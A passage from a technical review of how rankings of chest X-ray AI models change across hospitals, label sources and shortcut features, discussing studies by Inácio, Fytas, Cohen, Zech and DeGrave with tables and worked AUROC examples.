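| RAD-DINO | 79.2 (13.1) | 79.8 (12.7) | 78.8 (14.4) |
| MedCLIP | 79.3 (12.7) | 76.8 (15.0) | 76.5 (15.9) |
| BiomedCLIP | 75.0 (10.5) | 74.3 (12.0) | 71.8 (14.3) |
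| DINOv2 | 57.2 (26.2) | 73.4 (13.8) | 71.1 (13.6) |
| CLIP | 53.0 (20.3) | 50.7 (21.8) | 68.5 (13.2) |
| BioViL-T | 39.2 (41.4) | 58.3 (27.5) | 68.2 (19.7) |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.1 (21.5) | 63.1 (18.4) | 66.4 (22.0) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46.8 (27.6) | 50.4 (26.0) | 50.8 (24.6) |

RAD-DINO has the highest AUROC on adults with all three training methods. On children, it has the highest AUROC with partial and full fine-tuning and practically ties with MedCLIP under linear probing. BiomedCLIP has the smallest gap under linear probing and partial fine-tuning, and CLIP has the smallest under full fine-tuning. Four of the eight models can therefore rank first, depending on the training method and on whether robustness is judged by AUROC or by the gap.

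After full fine-tuning, CLIP has the smallest gap between adults and children, at 13.18 points, but only the fifth-highest AUROC on children. It starts from a lower AUROC on adults, 81.7% compared with RAD-DINO's 93.2%. Its gap is only 0.4 points smaller than DINOv2's, and both models' scores varied by one to about two points between training runs, so CLIP's first place on this measure could easily be chance.

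Which model ranks best also depends on the metric. By mean average precision, BiomedCLIP is the best model on children after partial fine-tuning, with 31.4% compared with 26.4% for RAD-DINO.

### How much of the order survives

The adult ranking predicts the ranking on children fairly well, despite these changes of winner. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the AUROCs, is 0.81 for linear probing, 0.93 for partial fine-tuning and 0.62 for full fine-tuning. By comparison, only one of the twelve pairs of datasets in Rafferty and Rajan's study had a correlation above 0.6. A researcher who tested only on adults would have picked RAD-DINO or MedCLIP, and either would have been a good choice for children.

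DenseNet-121's rank changes the most under full fine-tuning, from third on adults to seventh on children. However, its score on children had a standard deviation of 7.9 points over the three runs, and scores within one standard deviation would place it anywhere from third to seventh. After full fine-tuning, the three convolutional encoders, including BioViL-T's, have standard deviations of 4.9 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.8 to 2.0 for the five transformers. This difference may not be due to architecture, because Inácio and colleagues trained the convolutional encoders with a learning rate ten times as high, which could also make their results less stable.

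The most striking result in the study is BioViL-T's drop under linear probing, from an AUROC of 80.66% on adults to 39.23% on children, which is worse than chance. After full fine-tuning it reaches 68.16%, so judging BioViL-T by linear probing alone would be misleading.

The score of 39.23% has a standard deviation of only 0.10 because training the same small layer on the same frozen features gives nearly the same result every time. The standard deviation does not measure how the score would change with a different sample of children. Inácio and colleagues warn that some findings have few positive cases among the children, yet each finding counts for a fifth of the average.

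Judging by the mean average precision, these rare findings may have caused much of the collapse. Under linear probing on children, BioViL-T scores 17.4% and CLIP scores 18.3%, although their AUROCs are 14 points apart. Any weak model's average precision on a very rare finding is usually close to zero, so failing on rare findings can greatly lower the mean AUROC while barely changing the mean average precision.

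Comparing RAD-DINO with DINOv2 comes closest to isolating a cause, because their encoders have the same architecture and size. Under linear probing, RAD-DINO's gap is half of DINOv2's, which suggests that pretraining on chest X-rays helps. After full fine-tuning, RAD-DINO's gap is slightly larger than DINOv2's, but it still scores 7.7 points higher on children. The models also differ in the amount of pretraining data and some training details, so the kind of image may not explain the whole benefit.

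### Age or dataset?

The children's X-rays come from a different dataset, so Inácio and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of age from other differences, such as how the hospitals took the images.

One such difference is that five radiologists agreed on the labels of the adult test images, but a single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray. More label errors usually lower a model's AUROC, even if it reads adults' and children's X-rays equally well.

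The labels differ as well. The researchers kept five: no finding, pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour and other diseases. PediCXR has 15, and they left out those without an adult counterpart. A child whose only diagnosis is bronchiolitis, a common infection of the small airways, would then seem to be negative for all five, including "other diseases". A model that detects bronchiolitis and scores it under "other diseases" would be penalised for a correct answer.

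Earlier work that Inácio and colleagues cite gives some reason to think the images matter too. One pneumonia network fell from an AUROC of 0.95 on adults to 0.82 on children, a loss similar to that of the better models here. In another study, Tang and colleagues raised the AUROC on children from 0.893 to 0.963 by adapting a network with unlabelled X-rays of children. A network cannot learn from unlabelled images how another hospital assigns its labels, so at least part of that loss probably came from how the X-rays looked.

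A cleaner test would compare adults and children from the same hospital, with the same radiologists labelling both. This would rule out the scanner and the labelling as explanations, though the two groups would still have different diseases.

### Two embedding models on two datasets

*Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* compares Microsoft's MedImageInsight with Google's CXR-Foundation. The researchers froze both encoders and trained a separate small classifier on each encoder's embeddings for every dataset and finding. They tested each classifier only on the dataset it was trained on, so the results show whether one encoder's features are more useful at both hospitals, but not whether a classifier trained at one hospital works at the other.

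| Finding | MIMIC-CXR, MedImageInsight | MIMIC-CXR, CXR-Foundation | ChestX-ray14, MedImageInsight | ChestX-ray14, CXR-Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atelectasis | 0.833 | 0.823 | 0.863 | 0.822 |
| Edema | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.921 | 0.911 |
| Effusion | 0.958 | 0.941 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Opacity | 0.782 | 0.775 | 0.922 | 0.955 |

MedImageInsight has the higher average AUROC on both datasets, by less than 0.01 each time. The order reverses for edema and opacity. The confidence intervals for edema overlap on both datasets, so that reversal may be noise. The intervals for opacity overlap on MIMIC-CXR, but CXR-Foundation clearly leads on ChestX-ray14.

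That lead is hard to interpret because ChestX-ray14's original 14 labels do not include opacity, and the researchers don't explain how they obtained the label. If they combined several other labels, such as infiltration and consolidation, the two "opacity" tasks may differ.

### General-purpose multimodal models

A general-purpose multimodal model accepts images and text on any subject, so a user can show it an X-ray and ask for a diagnosis. Many tests of these models' medical ability use quiz questions and contain few chest X-rays.

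Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, found that the ranking of GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o depends on the task. GPT-5 scored higher on all five sets of medical questions, including one from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where it scored 80.9% to GPT-4o's 66.9%. GPT-4o scored higher on all five measures of report quality when the models wrote reports for MIMIC-CXR images. MIMIC-CXR is the only chest X-ray dataset in the study, so the results don't show whether the ranking changes between hospitals. Newer models have since replaced both.

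A model may earn part of a high quiz score without reading the images. GPT-5 still answered 67.6% of the journal's questions correctly after Gu and colleagues removed the images. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) applies a similar check to chest X-rays by including two text-only models alongside general-purpose models such as Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL.

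*CheXthought* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general-purpose model, on images from two hospitals, using 300 cases each from ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR. Two models trained on the project's own chest X-ray data beat it on every measure of written reasoning quality. This ranking was the same on both datasets, but Qwen3-VL was a weak baseline that recognised 76.3% of normal cases and only 4.3% of abnormal ones.

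The ranking was less stable in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, a tuberculosis study by Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026). The study compared the general-purpose model OpenCLIP with three medical vision-language models on 12,200 X-rays from four datasets. No model led on every dataset and every measure of reliability. One of the medical models, CheXficient, was trained on VinDr-CXR, so its result on that dataset is not an external test.

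These models have no fixed output for tuberculosis, so Akhtar and colleagues scored each image by how well it matched a description of tuberculosis relative to a description of its absence. Changing the descriptions altered the AUROC in 21 of 48 comparisons. The wording is therefore part of the classifier, and changing it could change a close ranking.

AUROC also depended heavily on whether the comparison patients were healthy or sick. With the same 200 tuberculosis images, it was 0.075 to 0.306 lower when the comparison patients had another illness than when they were healthy. On VinDr-CXR, the three medical models tended to give higher tuberculosis scores to images of pneumonia and lung tumours than to images of tuberculosis. In two of the four datasets, all the patients without tuberculosis are healthy, so differences in AUROC between datasets partly reflect how hard the comparison patients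 are to distinguish from those with tuberculosis.

A conventional model trained on labelled tuberculosis images reached an AUROC of 0.999 on held-out images from its source dataset, but 0.629 on each of two external datasets. Removing images that might appear in more than one dataset only narrowed this gap.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, give evidence of how such reversals can arise. They asked three medical models about six findings, using images from MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and OpenI. They made 36 comparisons between hospitals for the two main models, MedGemma and CheXagent. The false-positive rate differed significantly in 23 of them and the false-negative rate in 24.

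MedGemma and CheXagent shared only about a third of the significant differences, even though they were tested on the same images and labels. A hospital that is difficult for one model on a given finding is often not difficult for the other, so their ranking can reverse from one hospital to the next.

Some of the apparent difference between hospitals comes from which answers Yu and colleagues could score. On MIMIC-CXR they had to discard 79% of MedGemma's answers because the labelling program had marked the finding as uncertain or found no mention of it in the report. Among the answers they kept, 19% to 97% of the labels were positive, depending on the finding. At the other two hospitals, no finding was positive in more than 10% of cases.

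## The same images with different labels

Comparisons between hospitals usually change both the images and the way people labelled them. To isolate the effect of labelling, Fytas and colleagues labelled the same X-rays once from the image and once from the radiologist's report, then ranked the same models against both sets of labels. The rankings changed, most of all among the best models, though many of the models that swapped places had nearly equal scores.

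### Two sets of labels for each X-ray

The main dataset contains 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals, each with its report. Two consultant radiologists labelled every image as positive, uncertain or negative for each finding, without seeing the report or the patient's history. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants labelled the reports separately, without seeing the images.

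Fytas and colleagues did the same with 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, but without a senior radiologist. A finding counted as positive if either reader marked it as positive on the image. They also labelled the Findings section of each report, which describes what the radiologist saw, separately from the Impression section, which gives the conclusions.

The comparison covers atelectasis, consolidation, pleural effusion and lung opacity, a broad term for any area that looks abnormally white. The other eight findings were too rare to include.

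### Agreement beyond chance

Two radiologists who nearly always answer "no" will agree nearly always, so the percentage of matching answers says little about a rare finding. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose that, out of 100 X-rays, 20 are labeled positive from the image and 20 from the report, but only 10 from both. The labels match on 80 X-rays (10 positive and 70 negative), so p_o = 0.80. Chance would give p_e = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Fytas and colleagues use a weighted version, in which confusing positive with negative counts as a larger error than confusing either with uncertain.

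The table gives kappa for the Cambridge X-rays. The last column compares the final image labels with each consultant's report labels.

| Finding | Two image readers | Two report readers | Image against report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23 and 0.25 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22 and 0.24 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.43 and 0.40 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.56 and 0.54 |

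Labels from the reports and labels from the images match least often for consolidation. About 63% of the consolidations in the reports were not labeled positive from the images. Careless reading of the reports cannot explain this, because the two report readers agreed almost perfectly on consolidation. The senior radiologist's explanation was that consolidation is hard to tell from other opacities without the patient's history, which the radiologist who wrote the report usually had. A reader with only the image may choose the broader label.

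The mismatch is reversed for atelectasis, where 75% of the positive images had no positive label from the report. Reports rarely rule atelectasis out. One consultant found 58 positive mentions and 2 negative ones in the 650 reports, so nearly all the "negative" cases are reports that don't mention it. A radiologist may have seen a small collapse but not thought it worth reporting.

The image labels for atelectasis are also unreliable. One reader marked it on 44 images and the other on 165. The final labels have the same numbers of positive, uncertain and negative images as the second reader's, so the senior radiologist probably sided with that reader every time, which would make the final labels for atelectasis one person's opinion.

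Other hospitals' data show similar disagreement. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 Stanford X-rays, one from the majority view of five radiologists who saw the images and the other from a radiologist who read only the Impression sections of the reports. Kappa was 0.51 to 0.61 for effusion and −0.01 to 0.46 for atelectasis, depending on how the paper counted uncertain labels. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found that in 43% of 1,000 X-ray studies, the labels from the image and the report disagreed about whether there was any abnormality.

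Some of this disagreement comes from context. Jain and colleagues describe a report that was labelled positive for edema because it noted a decrease since an earlier X-ray, although the readers who saw only the new image found no edema. Some also comes from the labelling rules, because the Stanford report reader was told to mark only the most specific finding. A report of edema therefore left "lung opacity" blank, which counted as negative.

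Radiologists assigned all these labels, whereas most of the errors that Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists caught came from a program misreading the reports. Better text-mining would therefore not remove the disagreement, and using only image labels would not remove all of it. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), individual radiologists agreed with the majority at a kappa above 0.7 for nine findings, but at only 0.48 for airspace opacity.

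### Random errors and systematic ones

Wrong labels do not necessarily change a ranking. Suppose a fraction a of the images labelled positive are really negative, a fraction b of those labelled negative are really positive, and the errors are random. Then, on average,

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = 0.40 and b = 0.05, a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.72, and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.665. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.055, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance, but the order stays the same.

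*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across ten popular machine-learning test sets, and found that correcting them did not change the models' ranking.

Model rankings can change when label errors depend on what the image shows. If reports leave out small collapses, a model that is good at spotting them scores better against image labels than against report labels. The chest X-ray disagreements are larger than 3.3% and systematic, so they are much more likely to affect a ranking.

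### Which models changed places

Fytas and colleagues ranked 34 models by AUROC on the Cambridge X-rays and 26 on MIMIC-CXR. Some were convolutional networks from the TorchXRayVision library, and the rest were vision-language models tested both zero-shot and after fine-tuning. For the Cambridge test, the researchers fine-tuned these models on about 13,000 other X-rays from the same hospitals, using labels that a program had extracted from the reports.

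The table gives the Spearman correlation between the ranking by image labels and the ranking by report labels. The report labels come from the first consultant for Cambridge and from the Findings section for MIMIC-CXR.

| Finding | Cambridge, all 34 models | Cambridge, 10 fine-tuned vision-language models | MIMIC-CXR, all 26 models | MIMIC-CXR, 10 fine-tuned vision-language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
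| Atelectasis | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Consolidation | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Lung opacity | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

The correlations over all models look reassuring partly because they include models that would rank low whatever the labels. One network, trained only to find pneumonia-like opacities, scores exactly 0.50 on the other three findings, and several zero-shot models do worse than guessing on atelectasis. These are easy to separate from the good models, but someone choosing a model cares more about the order of the good ones, most of which are in the fine-tuned group.

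For atelectasis at Cambridge, GLoRIA, a fine-tuned vision-language model, ranks first by both consultants' report labels but ninth by image labels. MRM, another such model, ranks fourth by report labels and first by image labels. However, the image-label AUROCs are close. MRM scores 0.77 and GLoRIA 0.73, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.04. Nine of the ten fine-tuned models score between 0.73 and 0.77, so a small change in score can move a model several places.

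The tenth model, MFLAG, scores far below the other nine with either set of labels, which raises the correlation. Without it, the published AUROCs give a correlation of about −0.4 with the first consultant's labels. Because the scores are rounded and many are tied, this isn't evidence that the ranking truly reverses, but which of the nine is best clearly depends on the labels used.

Much of the instability comes from close scores, as the effusion results on MIMIC-CXR show. Image and report labels agree best on effusion in that dataset, yet the fine-tuned models' rankings under the two sets of labels correlate at only 0.36. By image labels, all ten models have AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, so there is little difference between them to rank.

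The reversal for consolidation at Cambridge is more informative. The best model by image labels is a DenseNet-121 from JF Healthcare, trained on CheXpert, with an AUROC of 0.90. It scores 0.77 and ranks 13th by report labels. Fytas and colleagues had fine-tuned the twelve models ranked above it on labels from Cambridge reports, but not this one. Those twelve may have learned to predict when Cambridge radiologists write "consolidation", which helps only when the labels come from similar reports.

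Results for the library's DenseNet-121 trained on several pooled datasets fit this explanation. Fine-tuning on Cambridge reports raised its AUROC for consolidation from 0.75 to 0.78 when measured against the first consultant's report labels, but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.85 when measured against image labels. The confidence intervals overlap, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The top-ranked model didn't always depend on the labels. MRM ranks first for lung opacity at Cambridge by every set of labels, and also on the average of the four findings.

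### Two sections of the same report

On MIMIC-CXR, report-derived labels can differ depending on which section of the report they come from. The kappa between labels from the Findings and labels from the Impression was 0.20 for atelectasis and 0.33 for effusion. For effusion, the Findings labels agreed better with the image labels (0.45) than with the Impression labels from the same report.

The rankings also differ. For consolidation, MedKLIP and one version of MGCA tie for first at 0.82 with image labels, REFERS leads at 0.76 with Impression labels, and MRM and one version of MedCLIP tie for first at 0.74 with Findings labels. All five are fine-tuned vision-language models. However, only 44 Impressions and 37 Findings sections were positive for consolidation, and the confidence intervals extend about 0.06 to 0.08 either way, so the changes in first place could easily be due to chance.

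The comparison between the library's pooled DenseNet-121 and its pooled ResNet-50 is a clearer case. The table gives their AUROCs for lung opacity on the same MIMIC-CXR images, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of labels | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 0.74 (0.71–0.77) | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) |
| Impression | 0.62 (0.57–0.66) | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) |
| Findings | 0.56 (0.52–0.60) | 0.59 (0.56–0.63) |

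DenseNet has a clear lead when the networks are scored against image labels. Against report labels, ResNet is ahead by 0.03, which could be chance, so a researcher using those labels would have found no advantage for DenseNet. At Cambridge, DenseNet leads for lung opacity with either kind of label. Fytas and colleagues list the same six training datasets for both networks, but the Hugging Face page for the library's ResNet lists a different set, so the architecture may not be the only difference between them.

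### The effect on comparisons between hospitals

Fytas and colleagues show that models can rank differently on two datasets of the same images if one has labels derived from reports and the other has labels derived from the images. They rank ordinary performance and don't alter the images or calculate a performance gap, so their study does not show that one model is more robust than another.

The Cambridge scores for consolidation show how this could mislead someone measuring robustness. If the report labels belonged to an internal test and the image labels to an external one, JF Healthcare's network would rise from 0.77 to 0.90, and the fine-tuned transformer version of MGCA from 0.81 to 0.88. JF Healthcare's network would overtake MGCA and also have the better performance gap, even though both tests used the same X-rays.

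Real studies mix labels in this way. Chapagai and colleagues, for example, trained on report-derived labels and tested on image-derived ones, and suspected that cleaner labels had raised their scores on VinDr-CXR. The Cambridge results make that plausible, since the average AUROC for consolidation was 0.77 with image-derived labels and 0.71 with report-derived labels.

The frequency of such effects is harder to estimate, because radiologists from one institution labelled both datasets, and those elsewhere may distinguish opacity from consolidation differently. On MIMIC-CXR, one reader marked consolidation on 181 images and lung opacity on 23, while the other marked 40 and 150. A finding counts as positive if either reader marked it, so the final labels combine the two readers' habits without resolving the difference.

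### Cohen and colleagues' case for a shift in labels

Cohen and colleagues attribute poor transfer between datasets more to labels than to images. For an image x with label y, p(x) describes which images a hospital produces, and p(y|x) describes how likely an image is to get a given label. A new scanner changes p(x), which they call covariate shift. If two hospitals would label the same image differently, p(y|x) differs between them, which they call concept shift, and a model that gives one answer per image cannot be right at both.

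Part of Cohen and colleagues' evidence is that some findings transferred well while others, above all infiltration, did not. Training on all the datasets together improved the scores, but they attribute this to including training images from the test hospital. They checked this by leaving each target dataset out of the training data in turn.

They also gave the same images to models trained on different datasets and measured how well the predictions agreed. Models trained on the same dataset from different random starting points had a kappa of 0.75 to 0.86. Models trained on different datasets often agreed less, especially on uncommon findings. Some pairs disagreed even though both models had high AUROCs, and some agreed even though both had low ones.

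Two good models can disagree because they make mistakes on different patients, so their disagreement is weak evidence about the labels. Pairs that agree with each other but not with the labels are more informative, because the target dataset's labels may be the ones that differ. But both models could also be making the same mistake.

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained one network with a separate output for each combination of dataset and finding. They added a penalty that pushed the weights for the same finding in different datasets to be similar. The weights for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still differed between datasets, which could mean that the labels had different meanings. However, each output was trained only on its own dataset's images, so differences between the images could also explain the result.

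Cohen and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from ChestX-ray14 images that other groups had relabelled. For pneumonia, the old and new labels agreed with an F1 of only 0.10. Much of this disagreement comes from a difference in definition, because they counted the new label "lung opacity" as pneumonia. Lung opacity was positive for 32% of the relabelled images, whereas the original pneumonia label was positive for about 0.5% of the ChestX-ray14 images they used. Two newer sets of labels, both for opacity, agreed with each other much better, with an F1 of 0.73.

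### How far the Cambridge results support it

The newer study gives stronger evidence that p(y|x) can change, because expert radiologists labelled the same X-rays both ways. The choice of labels also affected scores. On MIMIC-CXR, the average AUROC for lung opacity was 0.70 with image labels and 0.58 with labels from the Findings, a difference as large as many of the losses that Pooch and colleagues found between hospitals.

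Fytas and colleagues never changed the images while keeping the labelling method fixed, so their study does not show that labels matter more than images. Changing the labels reordered the leading models, but the correlations over all models stayed at 0.75 or above for every finding. By contrast, Rafferty and Rajan's seven networks had a correlation of −0.96 between MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, where five of them fell to chance level.

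The two studies also compare different things. Most of Cohen and colleagues' datasets have report-derived labels, so their argument holds only if radiologists at different hospitals report the same image differently. Fytas and colleagues compare reports with images within each hospital. Reports can omit much of what is visible and still be consistent between hospitals. Cardiomegaly may be an example, since predictions of it transferred well between datasets even though Jain and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.29 to 0.34 between labels from Stanford's images and labels from its reports. A direct test would have radiologists from several hospitals write reports on the same X-rays.

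Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers should not fine-tune models on a hospital's own data, because the models would probably learn only local biases. The Cambridge results mostly count against this as a general rule. For consolidation, fine-tuning on local report labels lowered the pooled DenseNet's AUROC measured against image labels, but raised it for the library's six other DenseNets, in one case from 0.66 to 0.82. Those six networks had learned something about the images as well as about how Cambridge radiologists write.

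## Models that recognise the hospital instead of the disease

A chest X-ray model can score well on a hospital's images partly by recognising where they were taken. If most pneumonia patients come from one ward, and that ward's scanner leaves a recognisable trace on its images, the trace predicts pneumonia. A model that uses this shortcut loses its advantage on datasets where the trace and the disease don't go together, so it can rank first on one dataset and lower on another.

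### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 frontal X-rays from three US hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH (the ChestX-ray14 images), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

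Zech and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. Their labelling program for Mount Sinai also counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The table gives the AUROCs for pneumonia on held-out patients for three DenseNet-121 models, one trained on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both.

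| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

External performance was significantly worse than internal performance in three of five comparisons. The NIH network did worse at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network did worse at the NIH, and the network trained on both did worse in Indiana. The other two comparisons tested the single-hospital networks in Indiana. They are weak evidence that performance did not drop, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there was 0.644 to 0.807.

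In the table, the network trained on both hospitals scores 0.931 on their combined data, far higher than on either hospital alone. On each single hospital, it does about as well as the network trained only on that hospital. Most of its lead on the combined data seems to come from comparing patients from different hospitals.

That would be easy if the network could tell the hospitals apart, so Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify them. It correctly classified 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of the Indiana images. (Rafferty and Rajan's later classifier did much the same for four public datasets.) One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average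 of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

### How pooling two hospitals raises the score

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Hospital A has 100 patients, 50 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B has 100 patients, 10 of them with pneumonia. Two models compete:

- The hospital model orders 70% of the sick–healthy pairs correctly within each hospital. It also recognises the hospital, and gives every patient from A a higher score than every patient from B.
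- The lung model ignores the hospital and orders 80% of all pairs correctly.

The pooled test has 60 sick and 140 healthy patients, which makes 8,400 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which a model gives the sick patient the higher score.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Hospital model, correct | Lung model, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sick from A, healthy from A | 2,500 | 1,750 | 2,000 |
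| Sick from B, healthy from B | 900 | 630 | 720 |
| Sick from A, healthy from B | 4,500 | 4,500 | 3,600 |
| Sick from B, healthy from A | 500 | 0 | 400 |
| All pairs | 8,400 | 6,880 | 6,720 |
| AUROC | | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The hospital model scores higher on the pooled test because more than half of the pairs compare a sick patient from A with a healthy one from B, and it gets all of those right. It gets every pair with a healthy patient from A and a sick one from B wrong, but there are only 500 of them. At a third hospital, all the patients come from the same place, so recognising the hospital doesn't help. If both models detect disease from the lungs as well there as before, the lung model scores 0.80 and the hospital model scores 0.70.

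In the real data, a model that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled test, almost the same as the Mount Sinai network. Given the sizes and pneumonia rates of the two test sets, about 74% of the pairs that the score compares must consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. To reach 0.931, the network trained on both hospitals must have ordered at least 97% of these pairs correctly, compared with about 90% for the Mount Sinai network. Within each hospital the two networks' scores differ by at most 0.016, so nearly all of the 0.069 difference on the pooled test comes from comparing patients across hospitals.

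Some of the success on those pairs may come from the disease itself rather than a shortcut, because very ill inpatients probably have more visible disease. The Mount Sinai network was trained without any NIH images, so it could not have learned that pneumonia is rarer at NIH, yet it still got about 90% of the pairs right.

The network trained on both hospitals has the highest AUROC of the three in Indiana, despite also having the largest gap between internal and Indiana performance, 0.116. The three networks rank in the same order in Indiana as on the pooled test, so the inflated internal score overstated performance in Indiana but would not have led anyone to choose the wrong network.

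### Changing the pneumonia rate on purpose

Zech and colleagues then built five training groups that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each group had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
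| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the internal and external scores are nearly the same. As the rates move apart in either direction, the internal score rises and the Indiana score falls. Sorting patients by hospital alone would score 0.50 with equal rates, 0.71 with rates of 9% and 1%, and 0.76 with the most extreme rates.

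The five networks rank in exactly the opposite order in Indiana to their order on the internal test, a Spearman correlation of −1. Two unrelated rankings of five would be exact opposites once in 120 times. The Indiana scores are imprecise, with confidence intervals of about ±0.09, so the order of neighbouring networks means little. But the four networks trained on unequal pneumonia rates all did significantly worse in Indiana than internally, and the balanced one did not. This is better evidence for a shortcut than a comparison of ready-made datasets, because the researchers changed the pneumonia rates and kept the hospitals the same.

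Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%, so the scanner predicts the label.

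### COVID-19 detectors with separate sources for sick and healthy patients

Early in the pandemic, many researchers took COVID-19 images from one collection and images without COVID-19 from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the label almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt this kind of detector and tested what it had learned.

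They assembled two datasets. Dataset I combined 408 images from an online COVID-19 collection, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with ChestX-ray14. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, because both parts came from the same region of Spain: 1,596 images from a COVID-19 collection called BIMCV-COVID-19+ and 96,270 from PadChest. The preprint of October 2020 gives these AUROCs for DeGrave and colleagues' DenseNet-121:

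| Training data | Internal test | External test (the other dataset) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second lost about 60%. Drawing both parts from one region did not help.

A fall like this does not by itself prove that a network used a shortcut, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Simpler networks had gaps just as large. The gap also remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. They checked this because the label might have meant something different in the Spanish collection, which defined COVID-19 by laboratory tests and may have included patients with normal-looking lungs.

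### Finding the shortcuts

DeGrave and colleagues looked for the shortcuts in three ways. They first made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributes to the network's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, the left–right markers, or arrows that authors had drawn on published figures.

They then trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators could change anything that distinguished the two groups. They changed how white the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease, but they also often added or removed markers and changed the borders of the image. The detectors usually classified an altered image as the opposite class, so the detectors must have relied on some of the changed features.

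The third method, editing the images by hand, gives the most direct evidence. The researchers swapped the markers between one COVID-19-positive X-ray and one negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image, but fell only from above 99.9% to about 99% for the positive one, so the marker affected the prediction but did not determine it alone. Both changes were far larger than nearly all of those from swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image also raised the estimated probability.

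Such checks were rare at the time. DeGrave (2024) reports in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that groups that developed COVID-19 detectors had each published only one to three saliency maps.

Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that new architectures had a limited effect on performance, while better data had a sizeable effect. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

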